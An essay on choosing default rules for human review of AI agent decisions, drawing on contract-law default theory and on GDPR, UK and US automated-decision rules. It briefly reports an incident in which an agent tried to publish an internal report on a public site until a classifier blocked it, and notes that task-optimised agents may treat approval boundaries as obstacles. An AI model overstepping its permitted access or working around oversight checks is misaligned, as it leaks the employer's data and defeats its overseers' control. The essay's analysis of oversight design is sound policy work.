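# Choosing default settings for human review of AI agent decisions

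## The decision, the parties and the possible defaults

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, changing records, sending payments, and granting or refusing requests. Some of those actions will be wrong, so an organisation that uses an agent must decide when a person checks them. A *default* is the rule that applies unless someone entitled to change it does so. It governs every case in which nobody changes it, which for a busy agent may well be most of them. Under *review by default*, a person examines the agent's decision before it takes effect, without anyone having to ask. Under *review on objection*, the decision takes effect immediately, and a person examines it only if someone affected objects.

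### Agents and their decisions

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that work towards complex goals over time, using outside tools, while people supervise them only intermittently. Earlier AI systems mostly produced an output, such as a score or a paragraph, for a person to act on, whereas an agent can act itself. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines an agent in engineering terms, as a component built on a large language model that reasons about a task and acts on it by calling *tools*, which are functions that fetch data or carry out an operation. For example, an agent with the right tools can refuse a refund itself, while a chatbot can draft the refusal letter.

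Only some of what such a system does counts as a decision. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a decision as a conclusion that follows some analysis and that may influence later actions or engage a person's rights. If a business accepts only certain payment cards, the business has made that decision and the payment system merely applies it. But if a lettings platform's software weighs an applicant's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks the lease, the software makes the decision. The ICO had decisions about people in mind, but the distinction also applies to an agent that deletes a directory. The deletion is the agent's decision unless a person had already determined that the directory should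 be deleted.

It is less clear where one decision ends and the next begins. Agents act in long sequences, and a series of permitted steps can add up to something nobody authorised (Tallam, 2026, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*). For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send a message outside the company, but still do harm by doing both in one session. A reviewer who sees one step at a time could reasonably approve each of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also calls it impossible by construction for a person to approve every step of a long task. The designer therefore has to choose whether to show the reviewer a single action, a plan or a finished result. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can have the agent ask before most commands,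 or have it write a plan first and ordinarily hold back its edits until they approve the plan.

### What a human review consists of

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Watching a dashboard would count as oversight, but review is narrower and means that a particular person looks at a particular decision and can change it. The person needs information, time and authority to do this.

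Reviewers need information about both the case and the system. Under the ICO's draft, a reviewer should take into account the data and factors behind the decision and should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. Many approval prompts provide much less information than this requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a person who reads "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are lending to the agent. More text doesn't necessarily help. Mitchell and colleagues describe users facing reasoning traces, tool calls and changing plans that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and add that an agent's account of its own behaviour can be misleading.

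Reviewers need enough time to think, and cases must reach them at the right moment. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a person who receives the wrong evidence, or who arrives after the change that matters, does not provide meaningful control. The number of cases also matters, because examining four hundred refusals in a morning is a quite different job from examining one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes how often people must intervene, and how much effort each intervention takes, among the factors that affect whether oversight is feasible.

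Authority is the power to change the outcome. California's privacy regulator made it part of the legal test for human involvement. According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information, and be able to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Formal power may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that where managers measure staff by throughput, overriding the system must not harm a reviewer's career. A clerk who may reverse any refusal but is appraised on cases closed per hour has little authority in practice.

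### The parties

The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The *user* gives the agent its task, the *reviewer* examines the agent's decision, and the *affected party* bears the consequences. The *developer* is the company that built the agent, and it often ships the agent with a default already set.

One person can fill several roles. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents commonly ask their users for approval as they work, so the person who wants the task finished is also the overseer who is supposed to slow it down. They argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers, deployers and users should share it.

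The overlap between user and affected party matters most for the choice of default. A user who is also the affected party saves time by skipping a review but suffers from the mistakes that get through. They may weigh the two badly, but they are risking their own time and files. When the affected party is an outsider, the deployer or user saves the time, the outsider suffers from the mistakes, and no one has to weigh the two. The outsider usually has no access to the settings either, and may not know that an agent made the decision. Often the only way they can influence the outcome is to object.

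The interests of a user and their employer can also overlap only partly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident among the company's own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. Publishing the report would have completed the user's task but leaked the employer's information.

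### The range of defaults

Several arrangements fall between reviewing every decision and reviewing only those that someone objects to. They differ in what triggers human review and in what happens when nobody acts.

| Default | What brings a person in | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Review by default | Every decision | The decision waits |
| Notice and waiting period | An objection before the period ends | The decision takes effect when the period ends |
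| Review triggered by risk or low confidence | A threshold, or a listed type of action | Flagged decisions wait; the rest take effect |
| Automated reviewer | A referral from a second model, or repeated blocks | Approved actions run; blocked ones do not |
| Review of a random sample | The draw | Decisions outside the sample take effect |
| Review on objection | An objection after the decision | The decision stands |

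Notice with a waiting period leaves it to the affected person to object, but lets them do so before they lose anything. Seattle uses this approach for gig workers. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, a company must give a worker 14 days' notice before deactivating their account, along with the records it reviewed. In cases of egregious misconduct, the company can deactivate the account immediately.

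Reviewing a random sample of decisions takes modest effort and lets the deployer estimate how often the agent errs, but it does little for people whose cases are not sampled. The ICO does not count ad hoc spot-checks as meaningful human involvement because they leave some decisions unchecked.

Review triggered by risk aims to direct human attention to the actions that most need it. The trigger can be a score, the system's own low confidence, or a type of action. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its coding agent, Codex, runs routine actions without review inside a *sandbox*, a confined part of the computer, but needs approval to edit files outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. The approach depends on where the threshold is set. With too many prompts, people approve mechanically, and with too few, the prompt comes after an irreversible step. *Authorization Architectures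 for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this calibration as an unresolved research question. A low-confidence trigger also misses mistakes the system is confident about.

An *automated reviewer* is a separate AI model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. When Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary, a second agent can grade the request by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's stated reason for separating the two is that developers optimise the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Claude Code's *auto mode* similarly uses a classifier to review actions before they run, except for read-only actions and most edits in the user's working folder. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking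 the user. In some unattended runs there is no user to ask, and Anthropic notes that the blocked action then doesn't run while the agent continues working.

Whoever conducts a review can do more than approve or reject the action. Tallam lists six other options: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's powers, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, or rolling back what the agent has already done.

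### Before or after the decision takes effect

The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes *human involvement*, which happens while the organisation is still making the decision, from *human intervention*, which happens afterwards, when the person asks for it. The ICO's example of a process without meaningful involvement is a bank whose algorithm decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. This is purely review on objection, because no employee looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. Under the draft, the bank would have to respond within a month of the challenge, or within three months if the request is complex.

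Whether three months is tolerable depends on what happens in the meantime. A customer with a low credit limit can probably wait, but someone with a frozen bank account may miss the rent. Some actions cannot be undone by any later review. An agent that consults a person only after taking such an action has provided notification rather than control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Many decisions are only partly reversible. An insurer can reverse its refusal of a scan in a minute, but it cannot undo the progression of the patient's illness during the weeks of delay.

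### Defaults and mandatory rules

A *mandatory rule* is one that the parties cannot change by agreement or by a setting. A rule can be mandatory for one party but not for another. A developer using Claude Code can usually change the permission mode mid-session with a keystroke, so the starting mode is a default. An administrator can disable auto mode for the whole organisation, which is a mandatory rule for the developer but not for the administrator, who can reverse it. The limits of three and twenty blocks are mandatory for both, because Anthropic lets nobody configure them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows the same division between a file of settings, such as who reviews approvals, and a file of requirements, such as which sandbox modes the organisation allows.

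Legislators can bind the deployer as well. On the ICO's reading of UK law, an organisation that makes significant decisions by purely automated means must let people obtain human intervention, and it cannot turn this duty off. Where the parties can still change a default, contract lawyers distinguish a majoritarian default, which matches what most parties would have chosen, from a penalty default, which disadvantages the better-informed party so that it must reveal information to avoid the default.

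### Three cases

**A coding agent about to run a command.** A user has asked the agent to clean up a software project, and the agent proposes a command that deletes files. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file write and shell command by default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". In August 2026 the company began moving new sessions to the automated reviewer instead. The user knows most about the project and which files matter, while the agent's developer knows more about how such agents fail. The user also stands to lose most, unless the command affects shared systems, in which case colleagues, the employer or customers may lose more. The user can refuse the command or change the mode, within any limits an administrator has set.

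**An insurer's system refuses a treatment.** Many US health insurers require *prior authorization*, which means the doctor must get the insurer's approval before treatment or the insurer may not pay. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers now use AI in deciding which treatments to pre-approve. Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older Americans, is testing this use of AI too. Officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The insurer knows its criteria and how often its system refuses, while the doctor knows the patient. The patient loses most and is an outsider to the system. Patient and doctor can object, but only the insurer can reverse its refusal,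 and it may have reasons not to review it closely. Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *Inside the Company Helping America’s Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments*, found that EviCore, which handles these requests for insurers, earns more under some contracts when it turns down more of them.

**A platform suspending a worker's account.** A delivery company's system detects a run of complaints about a courier and blocks the account. According to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, before Seattle legislated, companies often did this because of low ratings, complaint patterns or suspected fraud, without human review or stated reasons. A worker could lose a livelihood overnight over one disputed complaint. The platform has the records and knows what triggered the flag, while the courier knows what happened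 at the customer's door, which the records may not show. The courier has the most to lose, although customers are also at risk if the complaint is true and the account stays open. Only the platform can restore the account. The courier can only challenge the decision, and only if someone at the company is there to receive the challenge.

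## What contract law says a default is for

Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, notes that no real contract is a "complete contingent contract", meaning one that covers every possible event. A contract for a ton of wheat may state the price and the delivery date but not who bears the loss if a flood closes the railway. When the parties disagree about something they omitted, a court has to fill the gap with a default, which the parties could have replaced beforehand by writing their own term. Craswell points out that refusing to enforce incomplete contracts would itself be a default, under which the parties owe each other nothing. Likewise, if an organisation has never thought about human review of its agent, its default is that the agent's decisions stand.

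The usual advice is to choose the term most parties would have chosen themselves, called the majoritarian default. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, gives the example of a missing price. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a buyer and seller who name no price have agreed to a reasonable price at the time of delivery. Craswell sets out two economic arguments for defaults of this kind. Some events are so unlikely that nobody would pay a lawyer to plan for them, so the law's default will govern and should be a good one. For other events, a default that matches the parties' wishes saves them the expense of writing their own term.

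Both arguments rest on the assumption that the rule the parties would choose is also the best one. Craswell notes that this assumption can be wrong if outsiders bear some of the consequences or the parties misunderstand the risks.

### When the majority's choice is the wrong default

A default that suits most people can still cost more than the alternative. Anyone it doesn't suit can either opt out or put up with it, and will presumably do whichever is cheaper. The cost of a default is therefore a sum over all the parties it doesn't suit:

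cost of a default = Σ min(cost of opting out, loss from leaving the default in place)

Suppose 100 pairs of buyers and sellers face the same gap. Seventy pairs would each do $2 better under rule A, and the other thirty would each do $20 better under rule B.

| Cost of opting out, per pair | Total cost if A is the default | Total cost if B is the default |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for everyone | 30 × $1 = $30 | 70 × $1 = $70 |
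| $15 for everyone | 30 × $15 = $450 | 70 × $2 = $140 |
| $1 for pairs who prefer A, $15 for pairs who prefer B | 30 × $15 = $450 | 70 × $1 = $70 |

When opting out costs little for everyone, the lawmaker can choose the rule most pairs prefer, which is A. When opting out is expensive, the size of the stakes matters too, and the thirty pairs with more to lose outweigh the seventy. The minority's rule is also the better default if the majority can opt out at much lower cost. Craswell credits the point about unequal opt-out costs to two American law professors, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who coined the term "majoritarian default" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) and showed there that the majority's preference doesn't settle which default is best.

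A lawmaker can reduce these costs by tailoring the default, which means setting different rules for different pairs of parties. Craswell warns that tailored rules are more complex to draft. Lawmakers who can't list every case in advance also tend to use vague standards such as "reasonable", which are expensive to litigate and hard to predict. Human review that starts only above some level of risk is a tailored default with the same trade-off. "Review payments above $500" is easy to apply but will catch some harmless payments and miss some harmful ones. "Review significant payments" could do better, but only if people agreed on which payments were significant.

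### Hadley v. Baxendale and the penalty default

A penalty default is one that the better-informed party can escape only by revealing what it knows. Ayres and Gertner proposed the idea in their 1989 article, and the standard example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*.

*Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis, 2005) describes how Hadley, a mill owner, hired Baxendale to carry a broken mill shaft to a manufacturer who needed it as a model for the replacement. Baxendale delivered it late, and the mill stood idle for five days. Hadley sued for the lost profits, but the court refused them because Baxendale could not have foreseen them when making the contract. Under the resulting rule, a carrier who delivers late owes compensation for foreseeable losses but not for unusual ones that nobody mentioned.

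This puts pressure on the shipper, who knows what a delay would cost, to disclose any unusual stakes. Disclosure makes the loss foreseeable and lets the carrier take more care and charge more for it. Shippers with ordinary stakes can ignore the rule, but one who doesn't mention unusual stakes bears the extra loss alone.

In an invented example, 100 shippers each send a parcel. Ninety would each lose $100 if their parcel arrived late, and the other ten would each lose $2,000. With ordinary handling, 5% of parcels arrive late. Careful handling costs the carrier another $20 a parcel and cuts the figure to 1%. Carriers compete, so each charges only what its service costs.

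| | Low-loss shipper | High-loss shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a late delivery | $100 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss, ordinary handling | $5 | $100 |
| Expected loss, careful handling | $1 | $20 |
| Saving from careful handling | $4 | $80 |
| Cost of careful handling | $20 | $20 |
| Net benefit of careful handling | –$16 | $60 |

Ideally the ten high-loss parcels would get careful handling and the other ninety would not, but the carrier can't tell them apart.

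Suppose first that the default makes carriers pay for every loss in full. With ordinary handling, claims average $14.50 a parcel, and carriers include this amount in every shipper's price. A high-loss shipper that identified itself would instead pay $40, with $20 for careful handling and $20 to cover the remaining risk. So it stays silent, its parcel gets ordinary handling, and the $60 benefit of careful handling is lost. Low-loss shippers each overpay by $9.50. They could avoid this by agreeing to a cap on compensation, which would also reveal who the high-loss shippers are, but that would take ninety negotiations.

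Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier owes a silent shipper at most $100, and each shipper pays $5 for that cover. A high-loss shipper that stays silent also bears an expected $95 of uncompensated loss (5% of $1,900), so silence costs it $100 in total, while disclosure still costs $40. High-loss shippers therefore disclose, the carrier learns which parcels need care, and only ten shippers have to negotiate.

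Even so, the high-loss shipper will sometimes stay silent. Disclosure may cost more than the $60 it saves, perhaps because the clerk at the counter has no authority to change the standard form. A carrier with no competitors might also quote $95 instead of $40 once it learned how much the shipper stood to lose, and an hour of negotiation would use up the remaining $5 in savings.

Uncertainty about the loss can have the same effect. Geis credits Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, with extending the model to shippers who don't know whether they will suffer the unusual loss. Suppose the mill has a spare shaft that fails one time in ten. Silence now costs the miller an expected $14.50, the same as full cover with ordinary handling, so the miller gains nothing by speaking. If the miller also expects to claim for ordinary losses more often than other shippers, silence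 is profitable, because the standard price reflects the average claim. Replying to critics in *Hadley reprise*, Adler maintained that shippers of both kinds can end up on the same terms under a penalty default, but agreed "emphatically" that the default can separate them in some circumstances, perhaps a broad range.

Geis tested how well the *Hadley* rule would work with realistic numbers. The legal scholar Eric Posner had argued that nobody could gather the necessary data, and that lawmakers could not add up so many competing effects even if they had it. Geis took marketing research on how much people would pay for pens, cake and cans of Coca-Cola, and used it in a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Assuming perfect competition, the *Hadley* rule did better than full compensation in all three markets. Full compensation did better when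 high-value buyers were much more likely to suffer the unusual loss, when they faced much higher costs of opting out, or when low-value buyers got most of the benefit from the disclosed information. Several of the model's inputs were assumptions, and the goods were very different from the mill shaft in *Hadley*, so the study is stronger evidence that researchers can test the theory than that the *Hadley* rule is generally right.

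### Do penalty defaults exist, and do they work?

Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, went further than doubting the data and called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine", a phrase that Boardman quotes. Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults exist and should exist. In the symposium issue that carried the exchange, the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, Ayres explains that he was answering both Posner, who denied that contract law contains such rules, and the economist Eric Maskin, who seemed to deny that they are efficient.

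The dispute about whether penalty defaults exist is hard to settle because one rule can fit both theories. In the parcel example, ninety shippers out of a hundred are content with limited liability, so the *Hadley* rule is the majoritarian default as well as a penalty for the other ten. Contracts that are too vague to enforce raise the same difficulty. Economic analysts, including Ayres and Gertner, have described a court's refusal to enforce them as a penalty default, since people who sign a contract presumably want some deal. Stone (2026) argues in *Democratic Defaults* that the court is instead handing the question back to the parties, because a term such as a missing quantity is so particular to them that a court could not supply it without imposing its own view of what is fair.

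Whether nineteenth-century judges had penalties in mind matters less to someone designing a default. A regulator can adopt a penalty default on purpose if it works, whether or not any court has done so. In an earlier exchange, Ayres called Posner's charge that economic theory fails to predict existing law a "straw man", because the leading scholars were not trying to predict it.

Boardman argues that contract law contains at least one real penalty default, and that it does harm. The rule is *contra proferentem*, under which courts read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. Many courts apply it to insurers as a deliberate punishment, expecting them to rewrite the clause more clearly. Boardman thinks insurers have little reason to do so, because an insurer can be indifferent to the penalty as long as its competitors face it too and customers ultimately pay for it. Policyholders are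 also hard to inform, and in a fair number of cases the rule leaves them with a worse understanding of their cover. They end up paying for a penalty that doesn't reliably get them the information. Boardman expects similar trouble in other standard-form consumer contracts, the kind most people have with companies that deploy agents.

Craswell also describes a simpler risk. The parties may forget to opt out and be left with a rule that nobody chose for its merits.

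### Varied parties and unequal power

Both kinds of default require the lawmaker to know a lot about the parties. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, doubt that lawmakers can know enough. They observe that the old judge-made defaults are few and need almost no local knowledge. To apply the market damages rule, for example, a court needs only the contract price and the market price. Twentieth-century reformers wanted to add many more defaults, but the best term usually depended on the circumstances of a particular trade or pair of firms. The reformers could not learn these circumstances, so they wrote general standards instead. According to Schwartz and Scott, commercial parties contract out of these standards but leave the old rules in place. They accept a standard only when their contract also contains specific terms from which a court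 can work out what they were trying to achieve.

This is a good reason to distrust a single default for all AI agents. An instruction to provide appropriate human oversight resembles the standards that commercial parties rejected, because nobody can tell from it which decisions to review. A rule that a person must approve any transfer above a stated sum depends on one fact and can work in many businesses. A default that commercial firms keep is probably tolerable, because they can replace a bad one. Survival is weaker evidence for rules that govern patients or couriers, who mostly can't replace a bad rule and could live under it for years.

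In *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, Ben-Shahar (2009) raises a different problem: some gaps in contracts have no efficient answer. If a contract doesn't say whether the buyer pays before or after delivery, earlier payment usually helps the seller exactly as much as it hurts the buyer. Ben-Shahar calls such terms purely distributive, because they divide the gains from a deal without changing their size. Ben-Shahar proposes that courts fill these gaps with the terms that the parties' relative bargaining strength would have produced, which means favouring the stronger party.

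Ben-Shahar concedes that bargaining power is hardly a compelling standard of fairness, but argues that a default favouring the weaker party is futile because the stronger party will write it out of the contract. When a court strikes down an excessive term, Ben-Shahar would also have it substitute the most one-sided term the law still tolerates, because that stays closest to the bargain the parties made.

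Stone defends majoritarian defaults without relying on efficiency. On Stone's "democratic conception" of contract, people often cannot be certain what justice requires between them, and they have the moral authority to work it out together in good faith. When they leave a gap, a court should give them a fair and neutral starting point for that discussion. A term that typical parties would choose is a good starting point because it reflects what is usually fair without prejudging anything peculiar to their relationship. Since the court does not have to find the best rule for a varied population, Stone concludes that Schwartz and Scott's pessimism is unwarranted.

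Stone and Ben-Shahar discuss *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990), in which the price formula in a very long-term contract to ship iron ore had broken down. The court found that any rate from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton was reasonable. Ben-Shahar describes the court as splitting the difference because it had no systematic rule, and thinks courts should lean towards the stronger party in such cases. Stone approves of the court's attempt at neutrality because the two companies were clearly committed to continuing to work together, and also approves of its order that they negotiate later prices themselves.

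Stone sets two limits that matter when one party is much more powerful than the other. Courts should be cautious about treating the market price as neutral if one side has market power, because the price may reflect that side's interests. The parties to an agreement also have no authority to settle the rights of people outside it.

### Applying the theories to human review

None of these scholars was writing about AI agents. Applying their contract theories to human review is an inference, and some of them might well reject it.

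The majoritarian theory fits best where the user is also the affected party, as with a coding agent working on its user's own files. Most users probably want few interruptions, and those who want more can change the setting with a keystroke. This looks like the first row of the table of 100 pairs, where the lawmaker picks the rule the majority wants. But a user who doesn't realise that the agent can reach the company's live database won't know to opt out, so the effort of opting out includes finding this out. If many of the high-stakes users are in that position, the minority's rule can be the better default overall, even though changing the setting takes a second. Research on how firmly people stick with defaults suggests that this is a practical concern.

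A developer could also give the cautious minority something closer to the *Hadley* rule. The agent would run routine commands without asking, and users with irreplaceable files would identify those files. Like the miller, these users have the private information, and they can protect their files with a few words to the agent's developer or a line in a settings file, with little inconvenience to anyone else.

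More often, the deployer is the informed party. An insurer or a delivery platform can measure how often its agent is wrong, while the people it refuses or suspends see only their own cases. Review by default could then work as a penalty. Suppose a deployer's agent issues 10,000 refusals a month, and proper human review costs $5 per refusal, or $50,000 a month. The regulator lets a deployer switch to review on objection if a $100,000 independent test shows that its agent makes few errors. A deployer with an accurate agent recovers the cost of the test in two months. A deployer with a poor agent has no reason to apply, because it would pay for the test and fail. The decision to apply therefore reveals information, as the shipper's decision to speak does.

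The scheme depends on three features of *Hadley* that a designer could easily leave out.

First, someone has to receive the information and act on it. The miller's disclosure matters because a carrier hears it and adjusts its care and its price. A deployer that can turn off review in a settings menu escapes the penalty without revealing anything. The altering rule therefore has to require evidence before a deployer can turn review off.

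The penalty must also be real. Review by default pushes deployers to disclose only to the extent that reviewers have to do the work properly. If a deployer can pay people ten cents a case to click "approve", its monthly bill falls from $50,000 to $1,000, and it no longer has much reason to prove anything.

Finally, the disclosed fact has to stay true. A broken shaft stays broken until someone mends it, but an agent's error rate can change when its developer updates the model or when different cases arrive. An error rate measured in March on one version of an agent is weak evidence about the version running in October, so an exemption based on it should probably expire or lapse with a major change. Review by default has an incidental advantage, because competent reviewers produce a record of errors that a deployer can use to support its next application.

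Craswell describes how a default can also make one party tell the other about the rule itself. Suppose a buyer wrongly believes the law promises generous compensation, and the seller knows better. If the law sets the default at what the buyer already believes, the seller has to correct the buyer to pay less. The same reasoning could apply if people assume that a human reviews a refusal before they receive it. Under review by default, the assumption is correct unless the deployer tells them otherwise. Under review on objection, a deployer could leave the mistake uncorrected, and people might not object because they think someone has already checked.

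Sometimes the affected party holds the decisive facts instead. The courier may know that the customer's building was locked, or the patient may remember a bad reaction to an earlier drug that was treated at a hospital whose records never reached the insurer. A reviewer who checked these cases in advance would read the same incomplete file as the agent and could easily approve the same mistake. An objection supplies the missing fact. Reviewing only when someone objects also spares people with ordinary cases a review, much as the *Hadley* rule spares the ninety low-loss shippers a negotiation.

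For this to work, people must know which of their facts are unusual. The miller knew that the mill could not run without the shaft, but a patient who receives a refusal without reasons may not know that the insurer's criteria depended on earlier treatment. Each side then has information that the other lacks, which makes it harder to choose whom to penalise. Craswell raises this difficulty for contracts, where a lawmaker may not know which party is better informed and must decide whether to settle the question by category or case by case. Review can avoid the difficulty if the deployer discloses its reasons and records first and the affected party then answers them. Seattle's notice rule for gig workers follows that order.

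In Geis's analysis, the *Hadley* rule did badly when the people with the most at stake also faced much higher costs of opting out. Similarly, a seriously ill patient may have the strongest reason to object but the least energy to do it. Where that pattern holds, relying on objections will miss the cases that most need a reviewer.

### Where the analogy fails

Unlike the miller and the carrier, many people affected by an agent's decisions have no contract, no chance to bargain, and no way to adjust the price.

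Some people affected by an agent's decisions have no contract with the deployer or the user. If an agent publishes a confidential file, for example, the people named in it may never have dealt with either. A majoritarian default would reflect only what the user and deployer want, and both may prefer to save time. Craswell's warning about third-party effects applies here, as does Stone's limit on what two parties can settle between themselves. Even if every user would accept a setting, their acceptance doesn't justify it to outsiders.

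Others have a contract that they had no chance to negotiate. A courier, for example, must accept the platform's terms or find other work. Ben-Shahar's argument about futility is strong here, because a platform that writes the terms will remove any default it dislikes, and a default in the courier's favour won't protect anyone for long. A regulator who accepts this argument could follow Ben-Shahar and let the platform have the term it wants, or could make the protection mandatory. A mandatory rule seems better for deciding whether to review, because Ben-Shahar's criterion is for terms that only divide a fixed gain, and a review that catches errors increases the total gain. The criterion fits narrower questions better, such as who pays the reviewer.

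Stone's other limit matters if a regulator uses an industry's prevailing practice as evidence of what typical parties would choose. If deployers alone set that practice, it shows only what typical deployers would choose.

The theory is weaker still because people who object to an agent's decision usually pay nothing for the review. A high-loss shipper pays extra for careful handling, so the request is believable and the carrier covers its costs. When review is free, people with a trivial complaint and people facing ruin can send the same form, so the deployer learns little about the stakes from the number of forms it receives. Charging for objections would discourage some trivial ones, but it would also discourage poor people, whatever their stakes.

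Without a price, it is also harder to say what the parties would have agreed to. Once an insurer has refused a treatment, the patient wants a review and the insurer may not, and neither can pay the other to give way. It is better to ask what policyholders would choose before they know who will fall ill, given that their premiums pay for the reviewers. They might accept quick automated approval for routine scans but insist that a doctor review any refusal of cancer treatment. This is a reasonable way to imagine the bargain for people who both pay for the system and depend on it, but it doesn't help the person named in the leaked file, who gets no benefit from the agent's speed.

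Boardman's objection to penalties applies even where there are prices. If every insurer must review by default and each can pass the cost on in premiums, an insurer may not bother to seek an exemption. The incentive to escape the default could be stronger here than it was with ambiguous insurance clauses, because an exempt insurer would save money on every refusal and could undercut its rivals. But that depends on customers noticing lower premiums and being free to switch, and many Americans get health insurance through an employer, which leaves them little able to do either.

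Environmental law has a version of the penalty default that doesn't require a bargain between the deployer and the affected party. In the same Florida State symposium, Bradley Karkkainen describes "regulatory penalty defaults", which apply only if a regulated firm fails to make satisfactory alternative arrangements. The firm deals with the regulator, and people living near the factory don't have to negotiate, pay or know about the rule. Karkkainen argues that such rules can be more flexible than direct commands without giving up accountability. Review by default could take this form, with the regulator judging the deployer's evidence on behalf of patients, couriers and third parties. The regulator would need the staff and expertise to tell a sound test of an agent from one that makes the agent look better than it is. If nobody can do that, a deployer's disclosure is not a good reason to release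 it from review, and mandatory review is safer than a default.

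## Checking what the law leaves open

A deployer can choose between the two defaults only where the law allows it, and for many decisions about people, legislators have already chosen. The table compares six laws as of 5 December 2026 by which decisions they cover, whether a person must review those decisions before or after they take effect, who has to act for the review to happen, and whether anyone can waive it.

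| Law | Decisions covered | When a person reviews | Who must act | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Solely automated, with significant effects on a person | Before, or afterwards if an exception applies | Deployer before, affected person afterwards | Affected person can waive the bar, but not the later review |
| EU: Platform Work Directive (national laws due by 2 December 2026) | Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account | Before, and again on request | Platform before, worker afterwards | Nobody |
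| UK: GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (in force) | Solely automated, with significant effects on a person | Afterwards, with tighter rules for sensitive data | Affected person | Not the deployer |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions (from 1 January 2027) | Significant decisions without human involvement | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal | Affected person | The business can usually offer an opt-out instead |
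| California: SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated system | Before | Employer | Not the employer |
| Colorado: Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act (rules in draft) | Adverse decisions to which an automated output contributed | Afterwards | Affected person | Depends on the final rules |

### The GDPR's bar on solely automated decisions

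The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application would normally count as such a decision, while recommending a film would not.

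In *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article is worded like a right that someone has to claim. The deployer therefore has to involve a person in the decision or show that an exception applies.

An organisation may fully automate a significant decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To use health data or other sensitive data in such a decision, it also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

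Article 22 thus contains both defaults. A significant decision gets review by default, and an exception usually changes this to review on objection. The exceptions work as an *altering rule*, a rule that sets out what someone must do to replace a default. This one is demanding because the deployer must either prove a fact about the contract or get the affected person's clear consent. That consent must be freely given, and regulators seldom accept that a worker could freely refuse an employer. Someone who consents gives up the review beforehand, but Article 22 has no procedure for giving up the right to human intervention afterwards.

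Most disputes over the contract exception concern the word "necessary". EU regulators read it narrowly in their guidelines, so an organisation can't rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. A bank that receives 50,000 loan applications a day can argue that its staff could never read them all, but a landlord with twelve applicants would struggle to argue the same.

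### SCHUFA and recommendations that people always follow

The *SCHUFA* case began when a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and correct the data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

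The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that if only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

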